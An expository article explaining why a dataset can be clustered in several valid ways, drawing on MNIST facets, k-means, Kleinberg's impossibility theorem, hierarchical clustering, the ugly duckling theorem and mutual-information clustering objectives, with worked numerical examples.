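# Why One Dataset Can Be Clustered in Several Valid Ways

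## What a clustering is, and how one dataset can have several

Clustering is the task of dividing unlabelled items into groups. Biologists use it to delimit species, physicians to classify diseases and companies to segment markets. A common test case is MNIST, a dataset of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. One way to group the images is by digit, with all the 3s together and all the 7s together. Another is by stroke width, which puts a bold 3 with a bold 7 rather than with a thin 3. In *Multi-Facet Clustering Variational Autoencoders*, Falck, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe a neural network that returns both groupings, and they argue that there is no one "correct" partition of these images without prior knowledge of what the user wants.

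A partition divides a dataset into groups so that each item belongs to exactly one group. *A tutorial on discriminative clustering and mutual information* (Ohl, Mattei and Precioso, 2025) describes a clustering algorithm as a function that takes an item and returns a whole number from 1 to K, where K is the largest number of groups the user wants. The numbers are only names, so swapping "1" and "2" throughout leaves the partition unchanged. Even a small dataset can have many possible partitions. Two items have two (together or apart), and four have 15. Ten items have 115,975 and twenty have about 52 trillion, according to the entry *Bell or exponential numbers* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

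Almost all possible groupings of a dataset are useless. A clustering is valid if it follows a real regularity in the data and serves a stated purpose. Splitting MNIST by whether an image has an odd or even position in the file does neither. Grouping by digit does both, since 3s resemble one another and a post office needs to read them. Grouping by stroke width is also valid. *Morpho-MNIST* (Castro, Tan et al., 2018) measured the width in every image by enlarging the 28×28 picture fourfold, converting it to pure black and white, tracing the midline of the stroke, and doubling the average distance from that line to the nearest edge. The widths varied a good deal, and an engineer could use the resulting groups to check whether a digit reader copes with faint writing. A psychologist studying how hard people press should be more careful, because *Morpho-MNIST* attributes part of the variation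 to the makers of the dataset, who rescaled the original scans by different factors.

A facet is one attribute that divides the data. In MNIST, for example, digit and stroke width are two facets. If a user asks for a particular facet, by supplying labels or by naming it in words, that facet is the criterion. Without a criterion, the clustering an algorithm returns depends on how it compares items and what it counts as a good group.

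### Representations, distances and two standard methods

Clustering algorithms operate on a representation, the list of numbers that stands for each digit or flower. The simplest representation of an MNIST image is the brightness of its 784 pixels. Another could be the five measurements that Castro and colleagues took (stroke thickness, stroke length, width, height and slant), and a third could be the numbers that a neural network computes from the image. Two images that are far apart in one representation can be close together in another.

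After the representation, the next choice is a measure of how different two items are. Hennig (2015), in *Clustering strategy and method selection*, defines a dissimilarity as a function of two items that is never negative, is zero between an item and itself, and is the same in both directions. It is a distance if it also obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from x to z by way of y is never shorter than going straight. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each number. Hennig insists that no dataset has a unique true dissimilarity. His example is a melody played again, faster and in another key. The two performances are far apart if their pitches are compared moment by moment, but a listener hears the same tune.

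Small decisions at this stage can determine the clustering. For a study of social strata, Hennig and a co-author put savings on a logarithmic scale because ratios of wealth matter more than absolute differences. Zero has no logarithm, and some people have no savings, so the researchers first had to add a constant to every value. With a constant of $1, the step from nothing to $100 is about as large as the step from $100 to $10,000, and many methods will then put the people without savings in a cluster of their own, whatever their income or education. With $50, the first step shrinks to about a quarter of the second. They chose $50 because they judged that a household with no savings is not so different socially from one with a few hundred dollars, which they could not have learned from the savings data alone.

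K-means is the most widely used clustering method. The user fixes the number of clusters K, and the algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Place K centres in the space of the data, for instance at random.
2. Assign each item to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the items assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

This procedure lowers the sum of the squared Euclidean distances between each item and the mean of its cluster. As Ohl and colleagues point out, it is not guaranteed to reach the lowest possible sum, and the result can depend heavily on where the centres start.

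A Gaussian mixture model assumes that the data came from several bell-shaped clouds, one for each cluster. Each cloud has a centre, a covariance matrix (which records how wide the cloud is in each direction and how it tilts) and a share of the total. The standard fitting method alternates between two steps. It first uses the current clouds to compute the probability that each item came from each cloud. It then uses those probabilities to recompute the centres, covariance matrices and shares so as to make the observed data as likely as possible. When the likelihood stops rising, each item is assigned to its most probable cloud. K-means is close to the special case in which all the clouds are round and equally wide, and each item is assigned to a single cloud at every step instead of being given probabilities.

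A method's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one answer rather than to others that fit the data equally well. This includes the choice of squared Euclidean distance, of round or tilted clouds, of K, and of the starting positions.

### Four points, two answers

Using k-means to split four points at the corners of a rectangle, (±a, ±b), into two clusters is simple enough to check by hand. The points could represent four parcels, with weight in kilograms on the horizontal axis and length in yards on the vertical, both measured relative to the average.

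One way to form two groups is to split the points into left and right. The left pair, (−a, b) and (−a, −b), has its mean at (−a, 0), and each point is a distance b from it. The right pair is a mirror image, so the squared distances from the four points to their group means add up to 4b². By the same reasoning, the total for the top/bottom grouping is 4a². Of the five other ways to make two groups, one pairs opposite corners and four separate a single point from the other three.

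| Grouping | Cost | a = 2, b = 1 | a = 2, b = 3 | a = 1, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left / right | 4b² | 4 | 36 | 4 |
| Top / bottom | 4a² | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Opposite corners | 4(a² + b²) | 20 | 52 | 8 |
| One against three | 8(a² + b²)/3 | 13.3 | 34.7 | 5.3 |

With a = 2 and b = 1, the left/right grouping has the lowest cost, so the best k-means solution separates light parcels from heavy ones. If we record the same parcels' lengths in feet instead of yards, b becomes 3. The left/right grouping then has a cost of 36, and the best solution separates short parcels from long ones, with a cost of 16.

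A natural remedy is to standardise, which means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation so that the result no longer depends on the unit. The standard deviations here are a and b, so the rectangle becomes a square with corners at (±1, ±1), and the two groupings tie at a cost of 4, as the last column of the table shows. Standardising removes the effect of the unit but gives no reason to group parcels by weight rather than length, or the reverse. K-means also does not always find the grouping with the lowest cost. If the two centres start at (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the original rectangle with a = 2 and b = 1, each point is already nearest to the centre on its own level. The means do not move, and k-means stops at once with the top/bottom grouping, which has four times the minimum cost.

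Some methods give the same clustering whatever units the variables are measured in. Hennig notes that Gaussian mixtures do this if their covariance matrices can take any shape, because stretching an axis stretches the fitted clusters with it. (Four points are too few to fit such a model.) The drawback, which he describes for a related distance, is that the covariances in the data determine each variable's weight, rather than what the variable means to the user.

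### Facets, levels of detail and notions of a cluster

Clustering by weight or by length is a choice between facets, which is the simplest source of rival clusterings. *CoTeMIC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with photographs of flowers, which one can group by species (carnation, petunia, poinsettia, rose) or by colour (red, white). The paper also gives a formal definition. Given N images and M criteria, multiple clustering assigns every image a number from 1 to Kₘ for each criterion m, where Kₘ is the number of clusters for that criterion (here, four for species and two for colour). In Hennig's account, social class has the same structure, with more at stake. Marx divided people by ownership of the means of production, but one can also divide them by occupation, education, wealth or whom they talk to, and the choice of variables determines which classes an analysis can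 find.

Facets can be independent of one another. Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2023), in *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery*, designed Clevr-4 this way. It is a set of rendered scenes in which the shape, texture, colour and number of the objects each take one of ten values, drawn separately, so knowing that the objects are red doesn't help in guessing their shape. Making a cluster for every combination of values would avoid choosing between facets, but Falck and colleagues point out that the number of clusters this requires grows exponentially with the number of facets. Four facets of ten values need 40 clusters across four separate partitions, but 10,000 in a single partition, which is more than the 8,400 images in the smaller version of Clevr-4.

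Even within one facet, data can be divided more or less finely. Biologists recognise families and genera above the species and subspecies below it, and Hennig warns that clusters in biological data may appear at any of these levels. These partitions are nested, so an animal's subspecies determines its species, whereas the colour of a Clevr-4 scene does not determine its shape. In MNIST, too, ten is only one possible number of groups. One solution in *Clustering Optimisation Method for Highly Connected Biological Data* (2022) has six clusters. Four are almost pure (the digits 0, 1, 2 and 6), one merges 4, 7 and 9, and one merges 3, 5 and 8. *k is the Magic Number* (2019) would count finding a cluster of "bulbous" digits (6, 8 and 9) as a success, although it does not match the labels. The 8 is grouped with 3 and 5 in the first case and with 6 and 9 in the second, so there is more than one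 sensible way to form coarser groups.

*Measuring inter-cluster similarities with Alpha Shape TRIangulation in loCal Subspaces (ASTRICS)* (2021) reports a finer clustering, with 22 clusters that mostly correspond to one digit in one writing style, such as italic or upright. This clustering adds both detail and a new facet, slant. One could sort all the digits by slant and ignore their identity, but here slant subdivides each digit. Someone who looks only at the number of clusters would see the added detail and might miss the new facet.

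Even when the variable, the unit and the number of groups are fixed, a dataset can have several valid clusterings because "cluster" has more than one meaning. Suppose thirteen points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, and then at 13 and 14, and we want to split them into two groups. If a cluster is a connected stretch of points, the cut belongs in the widest gap, between 10 and 13, which gives a group of eleven and a group of two. If a cluster is a compact group whose members all lie near their mean, this cut is poor because 0 and 10 are far from the centre of their group. K-means measures compactness by the sum of squared distances from each point to its group's mean, which is 110.5 for this cut. Cutting between 6 and 7, where there is no unusual gap, reduces the sum to 66.8, the lowest possible for two groups.

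A firm that must serve thirteen villages along a road from two depots wants compact groups. Someone picking out a street in an aerial photograph wants a connected group, since the two ends of a street can be far apart. Van Mechelen, Hennig and Kiers (2023), in *Onset of a conceptual outline map*, list more than a dozen such clustering principles, including small differences within clusters, high density, a particular shape and near-empty space around each cluster. They stress that different principles lead to considerably different clusterings of many datasets, so the problem is not well defined without some input from the user. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) likewise treats the lack of an agreed definition of a cluster as part of the nature of the problem rather than an oversight, and accepts that different clusterings of the same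 data can each qualify as "true".

### Scoring a clustering against labels

Most researchers who develop clustering methods compare them using datasets that already have human labels. They hide the labels while the algorithm runs, then score its clusters against them. These labels are often called ground truth, and for MNIST they are the ten digits. In deep clustering, a neural network learns the representation, the cluster assignments or both. Falck and colleagues observe that in almost all work on deep clustering, researchers look for a single partition and score it in this way.

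Clustering accuracy, or ACC, is the share of items labelled correctly once clusters and classes have been matched one to one in the best way. The matching is necessary because cluster numbers are arbitrary. In symbols,

ACC = max over π of (1/n) × (number of items i for which π(cᵢ) = yᵢ),

where n is the number of items, cᵢ is the cluster of item i, yᵢ is its label, and π runs over all one-to-one matchings of clusters to classes. Ten clusters allow 3,628,800 matchings, and a standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best one without trying them all.

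Normalized mutual information, or NMI, needs no matching. It builds on entropy, H, which measures uncertainty: two equally common labels have an entropy of one bit. The mutual information I(C; Y) is the amount by which knowing an item's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its label. It is zero exactly when clusters and labels are independent. A common version of NMI divides it by the average of the two entropies,

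NMI = 2 I(C; Y) / (H(C) + H(Y)),

so that the score runs from 0 to 1. Many papers multiply it by 100.

A set of eight toy blocks contains two red cubes, two red balls, two blue cubes and two blue balls. An algorithm puts the four red blocks in one cluster and the four blue blocks in the other. This clustering has an ACC of 100% and an NMI of 1 when scored against colour labels. Each cluster holds two cubes and two balls, so either way of matching clusters to shape labels gets four of the eight blocks right. The ACC against shape labels is therefore 50%, which is the score for ignoring shape, and the NMI is 0.

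If the algorithm mistakenly puts one red cube in with the blue blocks, ACC against colour falls to 87.5% and NMI to 0.56; the two scores are on different scales. ACC against shape rises to 62.5%, because one cluster now contains one cube and two balls, and the other contains three cubes and two balls. A benchmark with only shape labels would therefore rank this flawed colour clustering above the perfect one.

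The contrast is sharper with more groups. Suppose a large dataset has ten colours and ten shapes, all equally common and independent of each other. A perfect clustering by colour produces ten clusters, each of which is one tenth cubes, one tenth balls and so on. Only a tenth of each cluster has the shape it is matched to, so ACC against the shape labels is about 10%, and NMI is about zero. A random assignment to ten equal clusters would score about the same. In a finite sample, both scores are slightly higher because clusters and shapes overlap unevenly by chance, and ACC uses the matching with the most overlap.

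## Proofs about clustering rules that see only distances or features

In the parcel example, changing the unit of one coordinate changed the best k-means clustering. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, studied rules that use no coordinates, only the distance between each pair of points. Such a rule f takes a distance function d on n ≥ 2 points and returns a partition f(d). The distances need not obey the triangle inequality, but different points must be a positive distance apart. The rule also determines the number of clusters. Kleinberg proposed three conditions that a sensible rule might meet.

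- **Scale-invariance:** f(αd) = f(d) for every α > 0. Converting all the distances from miles to kilometres must not change the clusters.
- **Richness:** for every partition Γ of the points, there is some d with f(d) = Γ. The rule must not exclude any partition in advance.
- **Consistency:** suppose f(d) = Γ, and d′ is another distance function with d′(i, j) ≤ d(i, j) whenever i and j share a cluster of Γ, and d′(i, j) ≥ d(i, j) whenever they do not. Then f(d′) = Γ. Pulling clusters tighter and pushing them further apart must not change the answer.

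Kleinberg proved that no rule meets all three conditions. The proof for two points is short. Any distance between them is a multiple of any other, so a scale-invariant rule either always joins them or always separates them, but richness requires that each outcome occur for some distance.

### The proof on three points

Three points A, B and C have five partitions: A|B|C (all apart), AB|C, AC|B, BC|A and ABC (all together). One partition refines another if each of its clusters lies inside a cluster of the other, so A|B|C refines AB|C, which refines ABC. A collection of partitions is an antichain if none of them refines another. The core of Kleinberg's proof is that the possible outputs of a scale-invariant and consistent rule form an antichain.

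Suppose such a rule returns AB|C when the distances are AB = 2, AC = 3 and BC = 4, and A|B|C when they are, say, 5, 6 and 7.

1. By consistency, the rule must also return AB|C whenever AB is at most 2 and both AC and BC are at least 4, because such distances only tighten the cluster AB and move C away from it.
2. In A|B|C no two points share a cluster, so consistency lets every distance grow. The rule must return A|B|C whenever all three distances are at least 7.
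3. Take AB = 2 and AC = BC = 4. By step 1, the rule returns AB|C.
4. Multiply these distances by 3.5 to get 7, 14 and 14. Scale-invariance requires AB|C again, but step 2 requires A|B|C, which is a contradiction.

The argument does not depend on these particular numbers. Its reverse shows that the rule cannot return both ABC and AB|C. If the rule returns ABC for distances whose smallest is 1, it must return ABC whenever no distance exceeds 1. Dividing 2, 4 and 4 by 4 gives 0.5, 1 and 1, so the rule would have to return ABC for those distances too. The rule also cannot return both A|B|C and ABC, because three equal distances can be scaled up or down to force either answer. It can therefore return at most three of the five partitions, the three that pair two points, so richness fails.

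With more points, the finer partition Γ₀ may have clusters of several points, so step 3 needs three levels of distance. Suppose consistency forces the rule to return Γ₀ whenever distances within its clusters are at most a₀ and all others are at least b₀, and to return the coarser partition Γ₁ under the same condition with a₁ and b₁, where a₀ < b₀ and a₁ < b₁. Let the distances inside the fine clusters be smaller than a₀a₁/b₀, those between fine clusters in the same coarse cluster be a₁, and those between coarse clusters be b₁. Then the rule must return Γ₁. After all distances are multiplied by b₀/a₁, those inside the fine clusters are below a₀ and the others are at least b₀, so the rule must return Γ₀.

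Kleinberg also proved a converse, which the online walk-through *Clustering* explains. For any antichain of partitions, there is a scale-invariant and consistent rule whose possible outputs are exactly the partitions in that antichain. The rule, called sum-of-pairs, picks whichever partition in the antichain has the smallest total distance between points that share a cluster.

### Single-linkage and k-means

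Any two of the three conditions are compatible, and single-linkage can illustrate all three pairs. It starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters whose nearest members are closest. It also needs a stopping rule. If points A, B and C lie on a line at 0, 1 and 5, the distances between them are 1, 4 and 5, and all three stopping rules in the table give AB|C.

| Stop when | Value here | Scale-invariance | Richness | Consistency |
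|---|---|---|---|---|
| K clusters remain | K = 2 | yes | no | yes |
| The next gap exceeds r | r = 2 | no | yes | yes |
| The next gap exceeds α times the largest distance | α = 1/2 | yes | yes | no |

The first version never returns one cluster or three. The second returns A|B|C if all the distances triple, because the smallest is then 3. The third version fails less obviously. *Kleinberg's Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, an online note, gives a counterexample that works with three points. If all the distances are 1, the limit is 0.5 and every point stays alone. Consistency requires the clusters to stay the same when AB increases to 2, because A and B are in different clusters. But the limit rises to 1, so A and B both join C and all three points form one cluster.

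Each version requires the user to supply a number (K, r or α). Fixing K removes the conflict if richness is weakened to match. *Characterizing Properties for Q-Clustering* (2012) notes that single-linkage is scale-invariant, consistent and "k-rich", meaning that it can return every partition into k clusters. Sum-of-pairs also has these three properties, since no partition into K clusters refines another, but the two methods can disagree. For thirteen points at the integers 0 to 10, 13 and 14, single-linkage with K = 2 cuts at the widest gap, between 10 and 13. The distances within clusters then total 221. A cut between 6 and 7 reduces that total to 107, so sum-of-pairs, which minimizes it, does not cut at the widest gap.

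K-means breaks consistency even when K is fixed, as an example with five points shows. K-means minimizes a total to which each cluster adds the sum of the squared distances between every two points in it, divided by its number of points. In the example, four points are at distance 1 from one another, and a fifth is at distance 1.1 from each of them. With K = 2, the best solution keeps the four together and the fifth alone, for a total of 6/4 = 1.5. The next best total is about 1.61. Suppose the four are then divided into two pairs, and the distance within each pair shrinks to 0.1 while all other distances stay the same. The old solution now has a total of 1.005, but putting one pair in its own cluster and the other pair with the fifth point gives only about 0.82. Most of the old solution's total now comes from the distances between the two pairs, so separating them lowers it.

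### What the theorem leaves open

Kleinberg's proof derives a contradiction by comparing one rule's outputs across many different distance functions, so it does not show that any particular dataset has several good partitions. Two tight clumps of points a mile apart have one obvious division into two groups, yet the theorem still applies to rules for clustering them. Giving up one of the theorem's conditions doesn't produce several partitions either. For example, single-linkage with a fixed distance threshold r returns exactly one partition of the MNIST digits, although people can group them by identity or by stroke width.

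Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), argue that the impossibility comes from the theorem's formalism and does not show that clustering can't be defined, as many readers had concluded. They replace the rule that must return one partition with a measure that scores every partition. Scale-invariance carries over directly. Richness now requires that every non-trivial partition (anything other than one big cluster or all points alone) has the best score for some distances. Consistency now requires that tightening a partition's clusters and moving them apart does not worsen its score. This is weaker than the original condition because another partition may improve more and overtake it. A measure can satisfy all three of these conditions.

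One measure that Ackerman and Ben-David propose is the weakest link. Any two points in the same cluster can be joined by a chain of cluster members, and the measure uses the chain whose longest step is shortest. The score is the largest such step over all pairs in all clusters, divided by the shortest distance between points in different clusters. Lower scores are better. For the points A, B and C at 0, 1 and 5, AB|C scores 1/4, A|BC scores 4 and AC|B scores 5. Ackerman and Ben-David also add a fourth axiom, that the score must not depend on which point is which. This excludes, for example, measures that double their value whenever two particular points are in different clusters.

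Measures that satisfy these axioms can still rank the same partitions differently. The average distance within clusters divided by the average distance between them also satisfies all four. For the thirteen points on a line, the weakest link is 1/3 for the cut at the widest gap and 3 for the cut between 6 and 7. The ratio of averages reverses the order, at 0.46 for the widest gap and 0.41 for the other cut. The axioms don't determine which measure to use, so someone who wants connected groups can choose the weakest link and someone who wants compact groups can choose the ratio of averages.

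### The objection to consistency

Ackerman and Ben-David also argue that the original consistency condition is too strong. They draw six clusters and then move them into three pairs, a change the condition allows. The six clusters are no worse than before, but three now describe the data better. Similarly, in the k-means example, a three-cluster solution has a k-means objective value of only 0.01 after the couples tighten, so an analyst could reasonably say that the number of clusters has changed and that consistency should not apply.

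Kleinberg had already considered relaxations of this kind. If a consistent change may also split clusters, the three conditions still conflict, but only because the rule must be able to return the partition in which every point is alone. A rule can be scale-invariant, meet the relaxed condition and return every other partition. If the change may either split or merge clusters, all three conditions are compatible.

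*Clustering Redemption* (Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, 2018) builds the number of clusters, K, into the consistency condition. K is first chosen by the "elbow" method, which picks the K that maximizes the ratio of the lowest cost with K − 1 clusters to the lowest cost with K. Consistency then applies only when a change to the distances leaves K the same. Single-linkage meets the modified conditions on all data, but k-means does not. The paper's counterexample has two clusters before and after the change, and uses the version of k-means in which each centre must be a data point. One point, u, lies 1.4 from its own centre, 2.3 from the other centre and 1.3 from v, a non-centre point in the other cluster. Reducing v's distance to most other points in its cluster from 1.6 to 1.3 makes v the new centre of that cluster, and u then switches to it.

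K-means meets the modified conditions when clusters are well separated and similar in size. Each point must be more than 5.3 times as far from any other cluster's centre as from its own cluster's centre, and no cluster may be more than one and a half times as large as another. K-means still fails Kleinberg's original condition, however strong the separation. Cohen-Addad and colleagues see their result as a step towards explaining why k-means works well in practice, but it has little bearing on data with several facets of similar strength. If objects differ as much in shape as in colour, their differences in shape put them too far from the centre of their own colour cluster to meet the separation condition.

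### Hierarchies in place of single partitions

Another option is to return a partition at every scale. In *Persistent Clustering and a Theorem of J. Kleinberg*, Carlsson and Mémoli (2008) study methods that assign a partition to each scale r ≥ 0, with clusters that can only merge as r grows. They prove that exactly one such method meets the following requirements.

- Two points on their own, at distance δ, merge exactly when r reaches δ.
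- In any dataset, no points merge while r is below the smallest distance.
- If a map from one dataset to another never increases a distance, then points that share a cluster at scale r in the first still do so in the second. Carlsson and Mémoli call this functoriality.

The method is single-linkage. If x and y are at most r apart, map a two-point dataset with distance r onto them. Its points merge at r, so x and y must too, and so must all the points in any chain with steps of at most r. To show that no other points merge, collapse each single-linkage cluster at scale r to a single point. The collapsed points are all more than r apart, so none of them merge at r, and points from different clusters cannot have merged in the original data.

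The third requirement is the most restrictive. Complete linkage, which measures the distance between clusters by their two furthest members, violates it with just three points. Suppose A and B are 3 apart, B and C are 4 apart, and A and C are 5 apart. A and B merge first, at r = 3. If the distance between A and C shrinks to 2, those two merge first, and B doesn't join them until r = 4. At r = 3.5, A and B are therefore now in separate clusters, although no distance has grown. Carlsson and Mémoli show that other methods qualify if the requirement covers only maps that never send two different points to the same point. One such method is a version of single linkage that breaks up all clusters below a minimum size. Complete and average linkage still fail this weaker requirement, according to *Classifying Clustering Schemes* (2010).

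Uniqueness here applies to the hierarchy, and the user still chooses the scale r. Carlsson and Mémoli welcome this choice and suggest looking for long ranges of r over which the partition stays the same. They take several such ranges as a sign that the data have structure at several scales. A hierarchy can therefore hold a division of animals into species and a coarser one into genera, but not both the colour and shape groupings of the toy blocks, because the red blocks and the cubes overlap without either containing the other.

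A 2025 paper by Arias-Castro and Coda studies axioms for hierarchies of whole populations rather than samples. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) adapts Kleinberg's conditions to hierarchies. Its version of consistency requires every partition in the hierarchy to remain there after a change that tightens that partition's clusters and moves them apart. New subclusters may form inside the old ones, which removes the source of Kleinberg's contradiction. Uncountably many methods satisfy this condition along with matching versions of scale-invariance and richness and a requirement that the names of the points do not matter. Single-linkage is the only standard linkage method among them, provided that it merges tied clusters all at once.

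In a five-point example from the paper, these methods find different groups. Apart from the whole set and the single points, single-linkage finds {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 3, 5}. A second method accepts a group only if each member is closer to every other member than to any outsider, and it finds {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}. A third requires the largest distance inside the group to be smaller than the shortest distance to an outsider, and it finds only {1, 2}. No group qualifies if the largest distance inside it must be less than half the shortest distance to an outsider.

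In this example the stricter methods only leave groups out. Kuroda and colleagues also prove that there are uncountably many methods, no two of which are compatible. For at least some distances, two such methods return groups that partly overlap, so no single hierarchy could contain both. This result is closer to plurality than Kleinberg's theorem because the rival answers concern the same distances. The disagreement is limited, since any finite collection of qualifying methods agrees on every group that is sufficiently well separated from the rest. How much separation is sufficient depends on the methods, and no threshold works for all of them. The proof does not show whether the rival groups would be useful.

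### The ugly duckling theorem

All of these results take the distances as given. One way to obtain distances is to count the features that two objects share, but a theorem published in the 1960s by the physicist Satosi Watanabe shows that this fails if every feature counts equally. A predicate is anything that is true or false of an object, such as "is red" or "is red or a cube". If predicates that are true of the same objects count as one, then n objects have 2ⁿ possible predicates, one for each subset. Each of the other n − 2 objects can be in or out of a subset that contains two given objects, so any two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates.

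With two swans and a duckling, there are eight predicates. The swans share two of them, and each swan also shares two with the duckling, which is how the theorem got its name. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022), gives a more careful version in which n is the number of complete descriptions an item could satisfy, so two predicates can differ even if they fit the same items. Two items with different descriptions share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates, and each satisfies 2ⁿ⁻² more that the other does not. If resemblance is the number of shared predicates divided by the number that at least one of the two items satisfies, their resemblance is always 1/3.

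Toy blocks show where the extra predicates come from. Four descriptions (red cube, red ball, blue cube, blue ball) give 16 predicates. A red cube shares one feature with a red ball and none with a blue ball if only colour and shape count. But it shares four of the 16 predicates with each of them, because the list includes combinations such as "is a red cube or a blue ball".

Such oddities could be excluded on the grounds that they are not real properties, but Blumson finds that many ways of shortening the list do not help. Removing the predicates that nothing satisfies leaves every resemblance at 1/3, while keeping only the complete descriptions reduces every resemblance between different items to zero. He argues that the philosopher David Armstrong's influential theory, which allows "and" but excludes "or" and "not", also gives every pair the same degree of resemblance. He proposes instead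 to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are.

The weights then determine which blocks belong together. If "red" and "blue" each have a weight of 3, "cube" and "ball" each have a weight of 1, and everything else has zero, then a red cube and a red ball share 3 of a total weight of 5, so their resemblance is 0.6. A red cube and a blue cube share 1 of 7, or about 0.14. Swapping the weights of colour and shape swaps these scores, so a method that groups similar blocks will sort by shape instead of colour.

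In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) later discussed the ugly duckling theorem alongside a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we can't decide from the observations alone which word to use in predicting the next one. Watanabe treats both cases as a relativity that comes from logic and language.

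The theorem gives only limited support to the claim that one dataset can have several valid clusterings. Without weights, it gives no more reason to sort the blocks by colour or shape than to put red cubes with blue balls, a grouping few people would find useful. With weights, it does not show that more than one set of them is right. There could be a single best set for everyone if naturalness fixes the weights, but they may change with the user's purpose if importance fixes them, and choosing between naturalness and importance requires philosophical argument rather than proof. In practice, no clustering program starts from all possible predicates. K-means on raw MNIST images gives equal weight to 784 brightness values and none to anything else, and a neural network that learns its own representation sets the weights during training.

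## Proofs about clusterings learned by neural networks

How much weight a neural network gives each feature depends on the training objective (the quantity training raises or lowers) and on the architecture, which limits the functions the network can compute. Common objectives have many equally good solutions, and restricting the architecture can rule out some of them.

### Mutual information and balanced partitions

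In many deep clustering methods, the network receives an item x and outputs a probability for each of K clusters. Training then increases the mutual information between the items and their clusters y,

I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y|x).

H(y) is the entropy of the cluster sizes, and it reaches its maximum, log K, when all K clusters are equally large. H(y|x) is the average uncertainty about a single item's cluster, and it falls to zero when the network is certain about every item. The mutual information, H(y) − H(y|x), therefore cannot exceed log K, and every balanced partition reaches that value when the network is certain about every item.

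Suppose six items lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, and K = 2. There are ten ways to divide them into two groups of three, and all ten score log 2, or about 0.69, because the formula does not use the items' positions. The obvious grouping, {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12}, therefore scores the same as {0, 2, 11} and {1, 10, 12}. An obvious grouping can even score lower than others if its groups differ in size. With items at 0, 1, 10, 11, 12 and 13, the split into {0, 1} and {10, 11, 12, 13} scores 0.64, while every split into three and three scores 0.69.

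The eight toy blocks have 35 balanced partitions into two groups, and all 35 tie for the best score. They include the partitions by colour and by shape, but also the one that puts red cubes with blue balls.

These calculations assume that the model can assign each item freely. *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering* (Ohl, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) tests such a model, with a separate adjustable probability for every point and cluster, on 100 points from three Gaussian clouds. The model spread the points evenly over three clusters regardless of where they lay. The later tutorial by Ohl and colleagues traces the problem back to work by Bridle and colleagues in 1992 and by Corduneanu and Jaakkola in 2002. A less flexible model can avoid it. If a model can only place one threshold on the line, the six items at 0 to 2 and 10 to 12 have only one balanced partition, which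 separates the three low items from the three high ones.

### Adding a distance to the objective

Mutual information is also the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of items in a cluster and that of the whole dataset. This divergence depends on how common each point is in the two distributions, but not on how far apart the points are. Ohl and colleagues replace it with measures that use distance, and call the resulting family of objectives GEMINI. One such measure is the Wasserstein distance. If two clusters are pictured as piles of sand of equal weight, it is the smallest average distance the sand must move to turn one pile into the other.

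By this measure, the six items' obvious clusters are 10 apart, since each item has to move 10 units. For {0, 2, 11} and {1, 10, 12}, the moves with the smallest total distance are 1, 8 and 1 units, an average of 3.3. No balanced partition other than the obvious one exceeds 4.7, so there is no longer a tie.

However, the user has to supply the distance, and the best grouping can depend on the units of the data, as it did for the parcels under k-means. With weight in kilograms and length in yards, the four parcels lie at (±2, ±1). The light and heavy pairs are 4 apart in Wasserstein distance and the short and long pairs are 2 apart, so the best grouping is by weight. If length is recorded in feet, the first distance stays at 4 and the second rises to 6, so the best grouping is by length.

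Ohl and colleagues saw the same dependence in their experiments. On points that form two facing crescents, a network separated the crescents when the distance between two points was measured by how many neighbouring points must be passed through to get from one to the other. They say Euclidean distance would have misplaced the boundary in much the same way as mutual information did.

Ohl and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 when clusters are independent of the labels and 1 when they match exactly. With a small convolutional network, mutual information scored 0.03 and the best objective based on pixel distances scored 0.05. Replacing pixel distances with distances between features from SimCLR, a pretrained model, raised the best score to 0.16. K-means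 on the same features scored 0.15, so nearly all of the improvement came from the features rather than the new objective. With the larger network ResNet-18, mutual information scored only 0.01. They suspect that this network can draw almost any boundary, which would make it behave like the model with free assignments.

### Independent factors and the rotation problem

One can first try to recover the separate factors behind the data, such as the width and slant of a pen stroke, and then cluster by whichever factor matters. A representation with one number for each factor is called disentangled. Most methods for learning one use a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder network turns each item into a short list of numbers, its code, and a decoder network turns the code back into the item. The designer specifies a distribution for the codes, called the prior, and usually makes the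 coordinates independent.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves that independence is not enough to identify the factors underlying data. If z = (z₁, …, z_d) consists of two or more independent factors and its distribution has a density, then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

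The simplest case is a pair of independent standard Gaussian factors. Let z₁ be stroke width and z₂ slant, each measured from its average, and rotate the plane by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Each new coordinate has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Uncorrelated coordinates of a two-dimensional Gaussian are independent, so u₁ and u₂ have the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂. A second decoder that rotates u back and then applies the original decoder therefore produces the same distribution of images. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two models, even though the first coordinate is width in the original model and a blend of width and slant in the second. Splitting the images at u₁ = 0 agrees with the split into thin and bold strokes for 75% of images, and with the split by slant for 75%.

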